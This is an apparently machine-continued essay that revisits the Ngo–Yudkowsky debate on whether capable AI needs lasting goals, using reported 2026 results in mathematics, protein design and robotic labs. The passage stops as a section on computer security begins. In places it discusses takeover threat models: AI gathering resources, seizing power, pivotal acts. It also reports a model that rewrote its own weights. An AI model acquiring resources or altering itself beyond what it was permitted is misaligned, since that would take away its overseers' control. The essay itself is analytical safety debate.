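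A proper test would run a very large modern network, trained only to predict text, in a good scaffold. No such test appears to have been published. The "before" scores for the Qwen models are no substitute, because the developers had already trained those models to follow instructions.

Yudkowsky's reasoning was partly right. He thought it was important that GPT-3 had no setting to make it search harder. Models now have one, and Dan and colleagues ran theirs at levels such as "high" and "max". Developers evidently also found that they had to add something to prediction to get useful agents, as Brown and colleagues had expected when they introduced GPT-3.

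But he also had a broader doubt about whether training on human text, followed by reinforcement learning from human ratings, would ever find the "deep patterns" behind science and engineering. His doubt didn't cover the main addition since then, which is rewards for results that a program can check. Even so, the success of this method fits poorly with his picture of text predictors. Training on about 10,000 practice tasks doubled the score of Qwen3-32B. That is too little experience to learn programming from scratch, so the network must already have had most of the skills it needed. Gwern made a similar point when he called reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

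The narrow forecast about layers therefore fits what happened, though no one has tested it. The belief that text prediction mostly yields shallow patterns fits less well. Ngo began his rival account, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, by observing that AI had met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with much less generality than people had expected. Coding agents support his account only partly, because they developed gradually, as he would have expected, but from unusually general networks.

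### Are language models only simulators?

Some alignment researchers argued that a language model, because it learns by predicting text, is a simulator that can imitate characters with goals, such as a burglar or a nurse, but has no goals of its own and stops when the text stops. They concluded that it would become dangerous only if developers trained it heavily to act, so people could safely get superhuman help from a model with little such training.

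One researcher who had argued for this in public later changed their mind. They had assumed that what was true of the models of the time would also be true of a model able to do original research. But such a model would have to get past obstacles nobody foresaw, so it would have the kind of goal-directedness that might be dangerous, regardless of how much reinforcement learning it had received.

A reader replied that a capable system must be able to work towards goals, but needn't have the same goal in every situation. The researcher thought such a system would be unstable, because someone who ignores free money every Tuesday will be annoyed about it on Wednesday and try to change. This is a reasonable expectation for a person, but a stateless network carries no memory from Tuesday to Wednesday. It could detect the conflict only if the same text included both days. Saved notes make that possible,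 so in this respect a scaffold with a long memory is riskier than the network alone.

"Simulator" may also be a poor description of what prediction requires. Suppose a web page lists scrambled passwords, each followed by the original. Passwords are much harder to unscramble than to scramble. The person who made the list started with the originals, but a perfect predictor reading from left to right would have to unscramble each password, an ability the writer never used. Another participant objected that real networks wouldn't learn to do this with a strong scrambling method. That is probably true, but the example also works with a weaker one.

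Training models only to predict has been fairly reassuring so far. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that such training should produce a predictor rather than an agent, and that this had stayed true as models grew. He estimated the danger from such training at 1–5%, down from 5–10%, though he had never thought it was most of the problem. The leading models of 2026 have also had a great deal of training to act, so the simulator argument no longer applies to them, even if it is right about pure predictors.

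### Agents without a memory of their own

After all this training, the network in an agent is still stateless. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, therefore argue that people should stop treating language-model agents as normal agents. A normal agent is distinct from its surroundings, continues to exist from one moment to the next, and is mostly consistent. Besides being stateless, a language model may answer the same question differently each time, can behave differently when the wording changes slightly, and knows its surroundings only through text.

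Perrier and Bennett think a scaffold doesn't solve this problem. If a program supplies the history, the agent's apparent continuity depends on how the program selects and shortens that history. If a summary leaves out yesterday's decision, the agent can reverse it. It may also be unclear which system made the decision, since many agents can run on one network at once. They recommend measuring how stable an agent is before, during and after its use.

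This is good practical advice, but it gives little reason to think that such agents can't do long tasks. A company can replace every employee and still be the same company, and Perrier and Bennett accept that law and stable institutions give companies their identity. Files and fixed instructions can do something similar for an agent. The text can also serve as a machine's memory, as in the proofs that a model can simulate any computer. Soares's behavioural sense of "wanting" requires only that the whole system keep returning to the same target, not that it have a lasting inner self.

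The leading systems of late 2026 appear to keep their weights fixed while people use them. The memory features that OpenAI and Anthropic describe for their coding agents and models store text outside the network. Downes (2026), in a commentary on a recent experiment, says the normal practice is to train a model and then freeze it. Companies don't publish every detail, so there could be exceptions.

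That experiment, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, is an early departure from it. They gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, its marked answers to mathematics problems and the means to run itself. Faisal explains in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (2026) that the model found a pattern in its internal numbers that separated finished answers from those that ran out of space. It then changed its weights to weaken this pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points.

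The model made its changes in a special session, much as a developer might update a product between versions. A system that did this continually while people used it would no longer be stateless.

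## What does the record in mathematics show?

Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed about mathematics more than about almost any other hard task. A computer can check a proof, and finding one needs no laboratory. In 2021 both thought theorem proving was the task most likely to be done by a system with no goals in the real world. Since then AI has proved some very hard theorems, but the systems that did it were much more general than the provers they had imagined.

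### The forecasts

Ngo thought an AI that practised on theorems set by another AI could become far better than any human at proving them without having goals about anything outside mathematics. Yudkowsky accepted the weaker claim that shallow patterns and a lot of search might be enough to prove a theorem such as the ABC conjecture, which relates the prime factors of two numbers to those of their sum. He wasn't sure that such a "shallow mind" would succeed, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out.

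He also pointed out that human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove small theorems on the way to big ones. A network like GPT-3 would need something outside it to direct it toward such goals. He had in mind a program like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, where a network suggests promising moves and an ordinary search program follows them several moves ahead.

A reader commenting on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* objected to Ngo's guess that Wentworth's argument fails for the Riemann hypothesis. The reader wrote that it would be foolish to attack such a problem directly unless it was already fairly easy, and that a capable system would gather resources first. Ngo repeated that he was asking only about the first AI able to do the task. He noted that humans took over the world without first proving the Riemann hypothesis, because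 evolution had shaped them more for something like building civilisations than for mathematics. He hoped AI would be relatively better at science than at seizing power. Another reader objected that people might have proved the hypothesis long ago if they had cared about it more.

Yudkowsky did not expect the hypothesis to remain unproved until humanity's end either. In a comment on *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he wrote that he was "pretty fine" with the idea of something proving it before the world ends. He considered designing nanomachines a problem of a different order of difficulty.

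According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky gave AI more than a 16% chance of being able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave it less than 8%. An OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. It had the same time limit as the human contestants, two sessions of four and a half hours, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools or internet access. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* said the method wasn't specific to the contest.

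One sceptical commenter pointed out that month that Olympiad contestants have about 90 minutes per problem, while good research takes months or years. The commenter thought an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was obviously not coming soon, but one arrived 16 months later.

### Mostly one prompt per problem

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reported that the manuscripts solved or advanced 372 problems, and that the three withdrawn papers had a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or advanced roughly 9% of them.

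A single prompt can start a very long run, and a program may make many attempts before it returns an answer. But in most cases no person told the model which approach to try next. From the outside, such a system closely resembles the question-answering system that Ngo and others had in mind. In mathematics, the text it returns is the finished product.

The most important manuscript proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. The proof combined ideas that number theorists already knew, some of them developed by Radziwiłł and his colleague Alexander Dunn. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts.

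One might expect the shallow mind Yudkowsky describes, with its wide memory and deep search, to find a proof of this kind. But the people who had invented some of the techniques had not seen how to combine them, so "shallow" seems a poor description of what the model did.

The 9% of problems that the model solved may be ones that happened to suit it, and it did not solve the rest. Some results were also harder to trust than others. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) found that about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check, so a person has to read the argument in the others.

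### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel rejects any step that doesn't. Turning an ordinary proof into this form is called formalisation, and it is laborious because mathematicians leave out much that experts find obvious.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the formal proof in 11 days under one researcher.

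Formal proofs suit teams of stateless agents. The work divides into lemmas, which are smaller theorems with exact statements. One agent can prove a lemma while another uses it, and neither needs to know about the other's progress. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, the lemma stays in the library, and a new call to the model can use it without any memory of how it was proved.

The kernel also removes most of the problem of compounding errors. Suppose that a proof has 17 million lines, that one line in a million is wrong, and that any wrong line ruins the whole. Without a check, the chance of a perfect proof is

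(1 − 10⁻⁶)^(17,000,000) ≈ e⁻¹⁷,

or about one in 24 million. With the kernel, the agent that wrote the bad line gets an error message and tries again.

As in the rewriting of Bun, however, the agents knew what they were aiming for. Their work on Fermat's Last Theorem is good evidence that a team of agents can keep working toward a goal throughout an enormous job, but Wiles and Taylor had already found a proof.

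### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, and it states that all the function's non-trivial zeros have real part ½. One consequence is a tight limit on how irregular the primes can be. If P(x) is the number of primes up to x and li(x) is the standard estimate of that number, then for every x from 2,657 upwards

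|P(x) − li(x)| < √x ln x / 8π.

For x = 1,000,000, the right side is about 550. The true count is 78,498 and the estimate is about 78,628, so they differ by only 130.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude. Alpöge is a number theorist and a junior fellow at the Harvard Society of Fellows who now works at Anthropic (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). The method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions.

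#### Who had which idea

Alpöge set the direction. He had planned since his student days to attack the problem some decades later, and he had tried to learn every tool that might help. He describes in his announcement how he found two very different ideas in a simplified setting and then guided the work to the right place to combine them.

He modeled his approach on an argument by Sergei Stepanov that proves an analogue of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. Stepanov's method limits how many points a curve can have by building a function that is zero at every one of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros. If each point is a zero of multiplicity ten, meaning that it counts as ten zeros, there can be at most 100 points. But multiplicity normally depends on derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

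The work led Alpöge and Claude to consider theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another with a different symmetry. A chain of them could serve as the multiplicity. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that the chain for a sum of length X should have √X links, or 1,000 for a sum of length one million. He expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and says there were tens of such moments. He had little mastery of some of the mathematics involved, and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

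This account rests largely on the memory of one participant, Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. He acknowledges that Claude drew up the timeline in his announcement and that, where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing a summary that might make no sense.

The timeline starts on 6 October, so the work took about six weeks. The formal proof has 17 million lines, an average of roughly 380,000 a day if the writing took the whole period. Claude must have written nearly all of it. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician Persiflage (2026) calls Alpöge perhaps the person most adept at using AI to prove new theorems. Persiflage doesn't say how much of this is due to skill and how much to better models and more computing power, but suggests that it must be some of both.

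#### Checking and understanding it

Alpöge released only the Lean code, because he hadn't yet mastered the mathematics around the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis (Mathlib is Lean's standard mathematics library). Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

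Understanding the proof is taking longer. Alpöge had also generated an ordinary written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unreadable. Its first theorem begins by stating that a number other than ½ is either larger or smaller than ½. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems, but it reduces the hypothesis to 13 further statements without proving any of them outright. AI was evidently much better at producing a correct proof, which Lean can check, than at writing a good explanation, which only a reader can judge.

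### One prompt or a team?

| | OpenAI's manuscripts | Fermat's Last Theorem | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | About 4,000 problems | A known human proof | An open problem and a mathematician's line of attack |
| Human direction | Mostly one prompt per problem | One researcher in charge of dozens of agents | One mathematician working with Claude for about six weeks |
| Result | 372 problems solved or advanced | A formal version of the proof | A new proof in formal form |

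These projects used different models on different problems, so we can't tell from them whether a single prompt would have been enough for the Riemann hypothesis. They do suggest that human direction is useful for different things. A single prompt is a low-effort way to find out which of thousands of problems a model can already solve. A team is useful when the job is too large for one run but can be divided. Alpöge's contribution was harder to replace, since he recognised which partial ideas were worth six weeks of work.

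He may also have had some help from OpenAI's model. He writes that he recognised one argument among OpenAI's results as Stepanov's method without multiplicity, and the first entry in his timeline is dated the day of OpenAI's release.

### What the results mean for the two sides

Ngo and Yudkowsky both accepted that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis before it could take over the world, so the proof alone doesn't show which of them is right. It is evidence against the view that problems this hard need a system with its own lasting aims, since the aim was in the prompt in OpenAI's case, and a person held the ambition for years in Alpöge's.

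A proof of 17 million lines presumably takes a great deal of computing power, so the reader who expected a capable system to gather resources first was right that it would need them. But Alpöge already had access to Claude, and nothing in the problem required Claude to acquire more resources.

Ngo's picture of a system that understands mathematics and perhaps a few sciences fits less well. Claude is a general model that also writes software and operates computers, and its developers trained it to complete tasks. This is roughly what we would expect from Yudkowsky's comparison of red and blue cars. But companies have commercial reasons to build one model for many jobs, so the first system to prove the hypothesis would probably have been general even if a narrow one could have proved it. Nobody has shown that a pure text predictor, or a prover trained only on mathematics, could prove it.

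Yudkowsky was partly right about an outer search. Lean rejected bad steps, and Alpöge supplied much of the direction. But the models also chose many of the intermediate goals in the text they wrote, which Yudkowsky had expected a network like GPT-3 could not do.

The proof alarmed Yudkowsky. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as calling the hypothesis the warning sign that people had most often named in advance. A week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Yudkowsky thought the methods should make AI very good at anything that people can definitively test, including improving AI itself.

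That is a reasonable inference for work where tests are as quick and reliable as Lean's. An agent can fail 10,000 times at a lemma in a day, using little besides computing power, and still end up with a correct proof. It also takes almost no time to measure whether a program runs faster than before. The inference is weaker where each test takes weeks or can mislead, because an agent then gets far fewer chances to correct itself.

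## Could a language model design nanotechnology?

An agent can test a proof in seconds using Lean, which accepts or rejects each step, but a new molecule has to be made before anyone can be sure it works. Nanotechnology is therefore a better test than mathematics of how far a system can get without contact with the physical world. However, "nanotechnology" covers two very different technologies, and one of them may be physically impossible.

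### Machines built atom by atom

Drexler, the engineer who later proposed dividing AI into many limited services, popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s. He used it for technology based on assemblers, which would guide chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules precisely. Assemblers could in theory build almost anything, including more assemblers. The self-replicating machines in Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo belong to this tradition.

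Self-replication matters because of the number of atoms involved. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. Drexler expected his smallest devices to carry out about a million reactions a second. If each reaction added one atom, a single device would need

5 × 10²² / 10⁶ = 5 × 10¹⁶ seconds

to build one gram, or about 1.6 billion years. Only an enormous number of devices could make anything useful, and the obvious way to get them is for the first ones to build the rest.

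Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, said in 2001 that "self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world". He argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit because they are made of atoms too. They would also be too sticky, because the atoms they moved would bond to them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his statement and replies that his objections apply to a way of building things, not to self-replication, which living cells already do.

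The two men then argued in letters published in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003). Drexler wrote that assemblers don't need fingers. The atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours when the molecule moves, and enzymes already do precise chemistry without gripping single atoms. Smalley accepted the example of enzymes but replied that they work only in water, so they can't build anything unstable in water, such as steel or a crystal of silicon.

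Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and positioning devices, with no enzymes, to bring molecules together. These devices would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules apart. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would ever work reliably this way.

Smalley's claim about water was too broad. Chemists already make diamond and semiconductors from hot gases. In a 2004 letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim. But Smalley's doubt about the number of usable reactions is harder to dismiss, because Drexler's case rested mainly on calculation and only experiments can show how many such reactions work.

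The physicist Richard Jones raised a different problem in *Soft Machines* (2004). At the nanoscale, heat keeps every molecule in violent motion and surfaces stick strongly to each other, so rigid gears would have to withstand both effects. Cells use soft, flexible molecules that assemble themselves using this motion, and Jones thought engineers would do better to copy them. Drexler had already pointed out to Smalley that biological machines build more machines despite the effects of heat. That shows reliable construction is possible at this scale, but it is weak evidence for rigid machines because cells use soft materials.

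Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, and physics may not allow one. If that is why an AI failed to design one, we would learn nothing from the failure about the AI's memory or goals. An apparent success would be just as hard to interpret, because no laboratory could build the design to test it.

### Proteins and DNA

Every cell is full of molecular machines made of protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. A short chain of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰, so nobody can try them all. DNA can also serve as a building material, because designers can choose strands that pair up and fold into a particular shape. In 2003, Drexler named protein engineering as one of the fields that could eventually lead to his factories.

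Designing a protein is only part of the work of getting one that does a job:

1. Choose a target, such as a protein that helps a tumour to survive.
2. Design a new protein that should attach to it.
3. Predict whether the design will fold and attach as intended.
4. Make the protein.
5. Measure what it does.
6. Revise the design.

A computer can do the second and third steps by itself. Making and measuring the protein require a laboratory, and useful revision depends on the measurements.

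### Does design require "wanting"?

Soares argued that a system can finish a long task in the real world only if it keeps returning to the same target after each surprise. One reader of his post accepted this for carrying out plans but doubted that it applied to design, because an AI might design a rocket or a nanofactory in one pass, as a language model answers a question. Human engineers would deal with the surprises by building a prototype, discovering what they had left out of the specification, and giving the AI a revised one.

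The reader expected Yudkowsky to reply that engineers try an idea, see it fail and try another, either in their heads or in a workshop. On this view, that process has the same structure as getting a plan back on course, so a system that is good at it could do that too. The reader found this less convincing as language models improved, because a big enough network might learn to do immediately what people can do only by slow reflection.

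Experiments can partly settle this. If a network's designs often work before it receives any test results, that kind of design doesn't require the ability to recover from failure.

### How a network generates a protein

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, demonstrated in 2020, made it possible to predict most proteins' shapes accurately from their sequences. Protein designers could use it to discard sequences that were unlikely to fold correctly, though it didn't design proteins itself. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington published RFdiffusion, which generates new protein structures using a method similar to the one behind AI image generators.

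To train such a network, a program takes known protein structures and moves their parts by random amounts. The network learns to estimate the original positions. To generate a new protein, the program starts with completely random positions and repeats a step like this one many times:

new x = x + a × (f(x, t, c) − x) + a little random noise.

Here x is the current set of positions, t is how disordered they still are, and c is the request, such as the shape of the target. The network's estimate of the finished protein is f(x, t, c), and a is a small fraction. The random cloud gradually turns into a plausible protein. Other networks then generate an amino acid sequence for it and predict whether that sequence will fold as intended.

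The network in this process is as stateless as GPT-3. The positions carry the progress from one call to the next, as text does for a language model, and the request includes the goal. Nothing in the outside world affects the design while the program runs, so it doesn't have to recover from surprises.

The method can also start from a few fixed atoms. An enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction, and usually needs a handful of atoms in precise positions to work. *De novo Design of All-atom Biomolecular Interactions with RFdiffusion3* describes a network that builds a whole protein around these atoms. The network did better than its predecessor on 37 of 41 test cases, but another network scored the results, and nobody made the proteins for this test.

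*TorchCraft* (2026) works more like the search that Yudkowsky described. A program adjusts a design until a structure-prediction network gives the result the user asked for. The search is explicit, but it optimizes only the score and ends when the design is finished.

None of these networks is a language model, since they work with positions in space rather than predicting the next token. The Evo genome-design models, from the Arc Institute and Stanford University, are closer to language models because they learned to predict the next letter of DNA, much as GPT-3 learned to predict text. In September 2025, researchers reported using them to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 worked. These genomes have only about 5,000 letters, compared with about three billion in the human genome.

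### How many designs work?

Most recent laboratory tests are of binders, proteins designed to attach to a particular target. The usual measure of a binder's strength is its dissociation constant, K_D. At a concentration c of the binder, the share of the target that it occupies is

c / (c + K_D),

so a lower K_D means a stronger binder. A binder with a K_D of 107 nanomolar (nM) occupies half the target at a concentration of 107 nM, and about 90% at 1,000 nM.

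The table compares three recent tests with an older record. *Evaluating zero-shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* combined 11 earlier studies, in which success meant only that the protein was soluble and had the right general structure. *ProteoCraft* (2026) tested binders for PD-L1, a common target in cancer treatment, and for IFNAR2, which is part of the immune system. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2026) targeted GM2A, for which nobody had reported a designed binder.

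| Design task | Proteins tested | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins with a chosen shape (11 studies) | 614 | 269 | 44% |
| Small binders for PD-L1 | 35 | 29 | 83% |
| Antibody-like binders for IFNAR2 | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| Binders for GM2A | 89 | 9 | 10% |

Two other systems did well. *SeedProteo* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, reports success rates of 70–80% on two targets. *TorchCraft* found binders for all four targets in one set of tests, with K_D values from about 2 to 60 nM.

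In some respects, these percentages overstate how often designs work. The nine binders for IFNAR2 include only those that cells produced in sufficient quantity. Researchers also discard most designs before making any. For *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding*, they ranked their enzyme designs by how accurately the key amino acids were placed, inspected them, removed those whose working part seemed out of the target chemical's reach, and made 36 of the rest.

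Even so, a laboratory that tests a few dozen designs now has a good chance of finding one that binds, without feeding any test results back to the network. This supports the view that an AI could design things in one pass, at least for a small part with a simple function.

Enzymes are harder to design. According to *Of Revolutions and Roadblocks*, early designed enzymes worked poorly, and researchers had to improve them by directed evolution, which means repeatedly making many altered versions and keeping the best. AlphaFold 2 and similar networks have made the first designs much better. But *Applications and limitations of AI tools in enzyme design* notes that a design has to meet several demands at once, including stability and the exact geometry of the reaction, and that many enzymes predicted to be stable still fail. In the 11 earlier studies, 65% of the failures were proteins that clumped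 together or wouldn't dissolve.

### Learning from failed designs

*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents at Google on designing aptamers, which are short strands of DNA that fold up and attach to a target. Existing prediction software handles this problem badly. The agents designed aptamers for two proteins over three rounds and received the laboratory results after each round. The table gives the share of new designs that attached to their target.

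| Round | Thrombin | Myoglobin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 167 (0%) | 20 of 196 (10%) |
| 2 | 54 of 208 (26%) | 9 of 244 (4%) |
| 3 | 131 of 311 (42%) | 184 of 549 (34%) |

The first thrombin designs failed because they stuck to the extra DNA that the laboratory adds to each strand for copying. The agents added a sort of clamp to hold the next designs in shape. In the second round for myoglobin, the agents relied too heavily on a family of folds called G-quadruplexes, and many of these designs also stuck to other proteins. An agent worked this out from the raw data without human help. In the third round, the agents switched most of the designs to other folds, and the share of binders that attached only to myoglobin rose from 19% to 72%.

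Software could not have replaced these experiments. Cutts and colleagues measured how often each of 12 computer-generated scores ranked a random binder above a random non-binder. Guessing gets this right 50% of the time. The score from Boltz-2, a program that predicts how molecules fit together, was right 49.9% of the time. The best of the 12 was right 76% of the time, but it measured only how cleanly the DNA folded and took no account of the target.

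Some of the improvement may have come from better tools rather than the laboratory data. Google gave the agents these tools after the first round, and no comparison group received them without the data. The aptamers that the agents designed from scratch bound weakly, with a K_D above 1,000 nM. The stronger ones, at 25 to 133 nM, were based on designs from earlier research.

Each round took about ten days and cost about $3 per design. A round of protein tests usually takes three to six weeks, so a project that needs many revisions would be much slower with proteins.

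### What general language models add

A network like RFdiffusion can't select which protein is worth targeting or detect that a request makes no sense. A general language model can do some of this. In the GM2A project, a language-model agent researched the target protein and described possible binders in ordinary English. Prompteina, a generator that Lee and colleagues had trained on captioned protein structures, then turned the descriptions into proteins.

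Language models can also operate older software. In *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026), a language model ran Rosetta, a widely used package for modelling proteins. The model's designs matched those of specialised networks for ordinary proteins. They were better than human experts' designs for proteins with amino acids outside the standard 20, for which there is little training data. Besides a good prompt, the model needed a scaffold that turned Rosetta's complicated commands into simpler actions.

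Such agents do seem to benefit from coherence, in the modest sense of keeping to one aim during a task. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) compared how models used protein-design tools and found that the stronger ones stood out by carrying the design from one step to the next and checking it against the requirements before submitting it, rather than by choosing better tools.

Choosing the next experiment is harder. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026), models had to find a scientific law by running simulated experiments. The law included a narrow peak that the first measurements could easily miss. When they missed it, a smooth curve fitted the data well, so the models had little reason to measure in the gap between points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the correct law in all ten trials in which it took at least three measurements across the peak. It was much better at explaining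 an anomaly than at looking for one. This weakness matters for Yudkowsky's argument because he thought a pivotal act would require an AI to decide which experiments to run, but spreading the first measurements more widely might fix much of the problem.

### A robotic laboratory

In OpenAI's experiment with Red Queen Bio, scientists did the physical work by hand. OpenAI later connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory belonging to the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong et al.) describes how the system looked for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The method mixes the contents of broken-open bacteria with DNA and various chemicals. A small change to one ingredient can alter the effects of several others, so the best mixture is hard to work out in advance.

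GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells, enough to test 78 mixtures four times each. Robots filled the plates and measured how much of a fluorescent protein each mixture produced. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote notes on them, and designed the next plates. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 of these plates.

The cheapest mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre.

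People did more of this work than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ginkgo's staff prepared the chemicals, loaded the machines and wrote the instructions for the robots. After GPT-5 wrote in its notes that identical mixtures were giving very different results, the staff changed the stock solutions to make the robots more accurate. They also bought ingredients GPT-5 had suggested.

The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, after GPT-5 had gained access to the internet and data-analysis software and the staff had given it a paper on the previous record. The staff had also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, so we can't tell how much of the 40% was due to GPT-5.

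Smith and colleagues found serious errors in only two of the 480 plates. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars. But the low error rate is due to both GPT-5 and a program that had already rejected designs that broke the laboratory's rules. GPT-5 had to produce twice as many designs as the laboratory needed because some didn't pass.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on 12 other proteins, it produced six of them in amounts large enough to see with a standard test.

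Agents may soon take over more of the staff's work. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a standard way for agents to control microscopes, robotic arms and other equipment. Agents can adjust a running experiment and sometimes recover from equipment faults. This is much closer to responding to unexpected events than generating a protein is.

### More ideas than experiments

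Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that about 44% thought the main obstacle in their research had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as doing experiments and collecting data.

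A laboratory's backlog of untested ideas can grow quickly even if it keeps working at the same speed. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and its staff come up with eight. If AI helps them come up with 20, the backlog will grow by ten every month, and better suggestions will help only if they change which ideas get tested.

The survey relies on scientists' own impressions, and its participants came from online panels that may have included too many keen users of AI. A longer list of hypotheses may also contain more bad ones. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the time saved on checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that more than half of an average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT were about reading and writing, which laboratory robots would not speed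 up.

Robotic laboratories could reduce the backlog in some fields. But James Zou, a Stanford researcher who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are still mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and the equipment can be extremely expensive.

### From one protein to a machine

A stateless network can already propose a binder and predict its shape without new measurements, largely because people have spent decades measuring proteins. Prompteina's training data contained about 1.8 million structures, some measured and others predicted by networks trained on measurements. Prediction worked badly for aptamers, where there is far less data. Nobody has such data for Drexler's assemblers, so a network asked to design one would have to rely on general physics and chemistry, or on new experiments.

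A machine also needs many parts. Suppose it has 20, and each design has a 50% chance of working. The chance that all 20 work at the first attempt is

0.5²⁰ ≈ 1 in a million.

If a laboratory can test each part separately and replace the ones that fail, it will need only about 40 tests on average. Repeated physical testing makes an almost hopeless task fairly easy, even though the network that designs the parts has not improved.

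This works only if each part's faults show up when it is tested alone. Two proteins may each work alone but clump together in the same cell, which no test of a single part would reveal. The laboratory would then have to build the whole machine, find the fault and change several parts at once, perhaps many times. Someone or something would have to keep the project directed at the same result for months or years, but that could be a research team or an agent with good records rather than the network that generates the proteins.

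## Could a language model defeat computer-security experts?

Computer security suits language models better than nanotechnology does, because an attacker can try an attack on a private copy of a program in seconds, while testing a new molecule takes days or weeks. Defeating security experts can mean finding a weakness they missed or breaking into a system they are guarding. An attacker can look for a weakness on a private copy, but breaking into a real organisation also requires getting past people who notice the attack and respond.

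| | Finding a weakness | Breaking into a live system |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A published design or a program's code | A network the attacker can see only in part |
| Memory | Notes on which ideas have failed | An up-to-date record of what the attacker can reach |
| Feedback | Tests on a private copy, as often as needed | Responses from the real system, where a failed attempt may alert the staff |
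| Persistence | Continuing past dead ends, with no deadline | Continuing while defenders repair the system |

A system that only answers questions could in principle find a weakness, because the result can be written down as a mathematical argument or a description of a fault. Breaking into a live system is closer to the long projects Soares had in mind, which require adapting to each surprise while still pursuing the same goal.

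### The attack on HAWK

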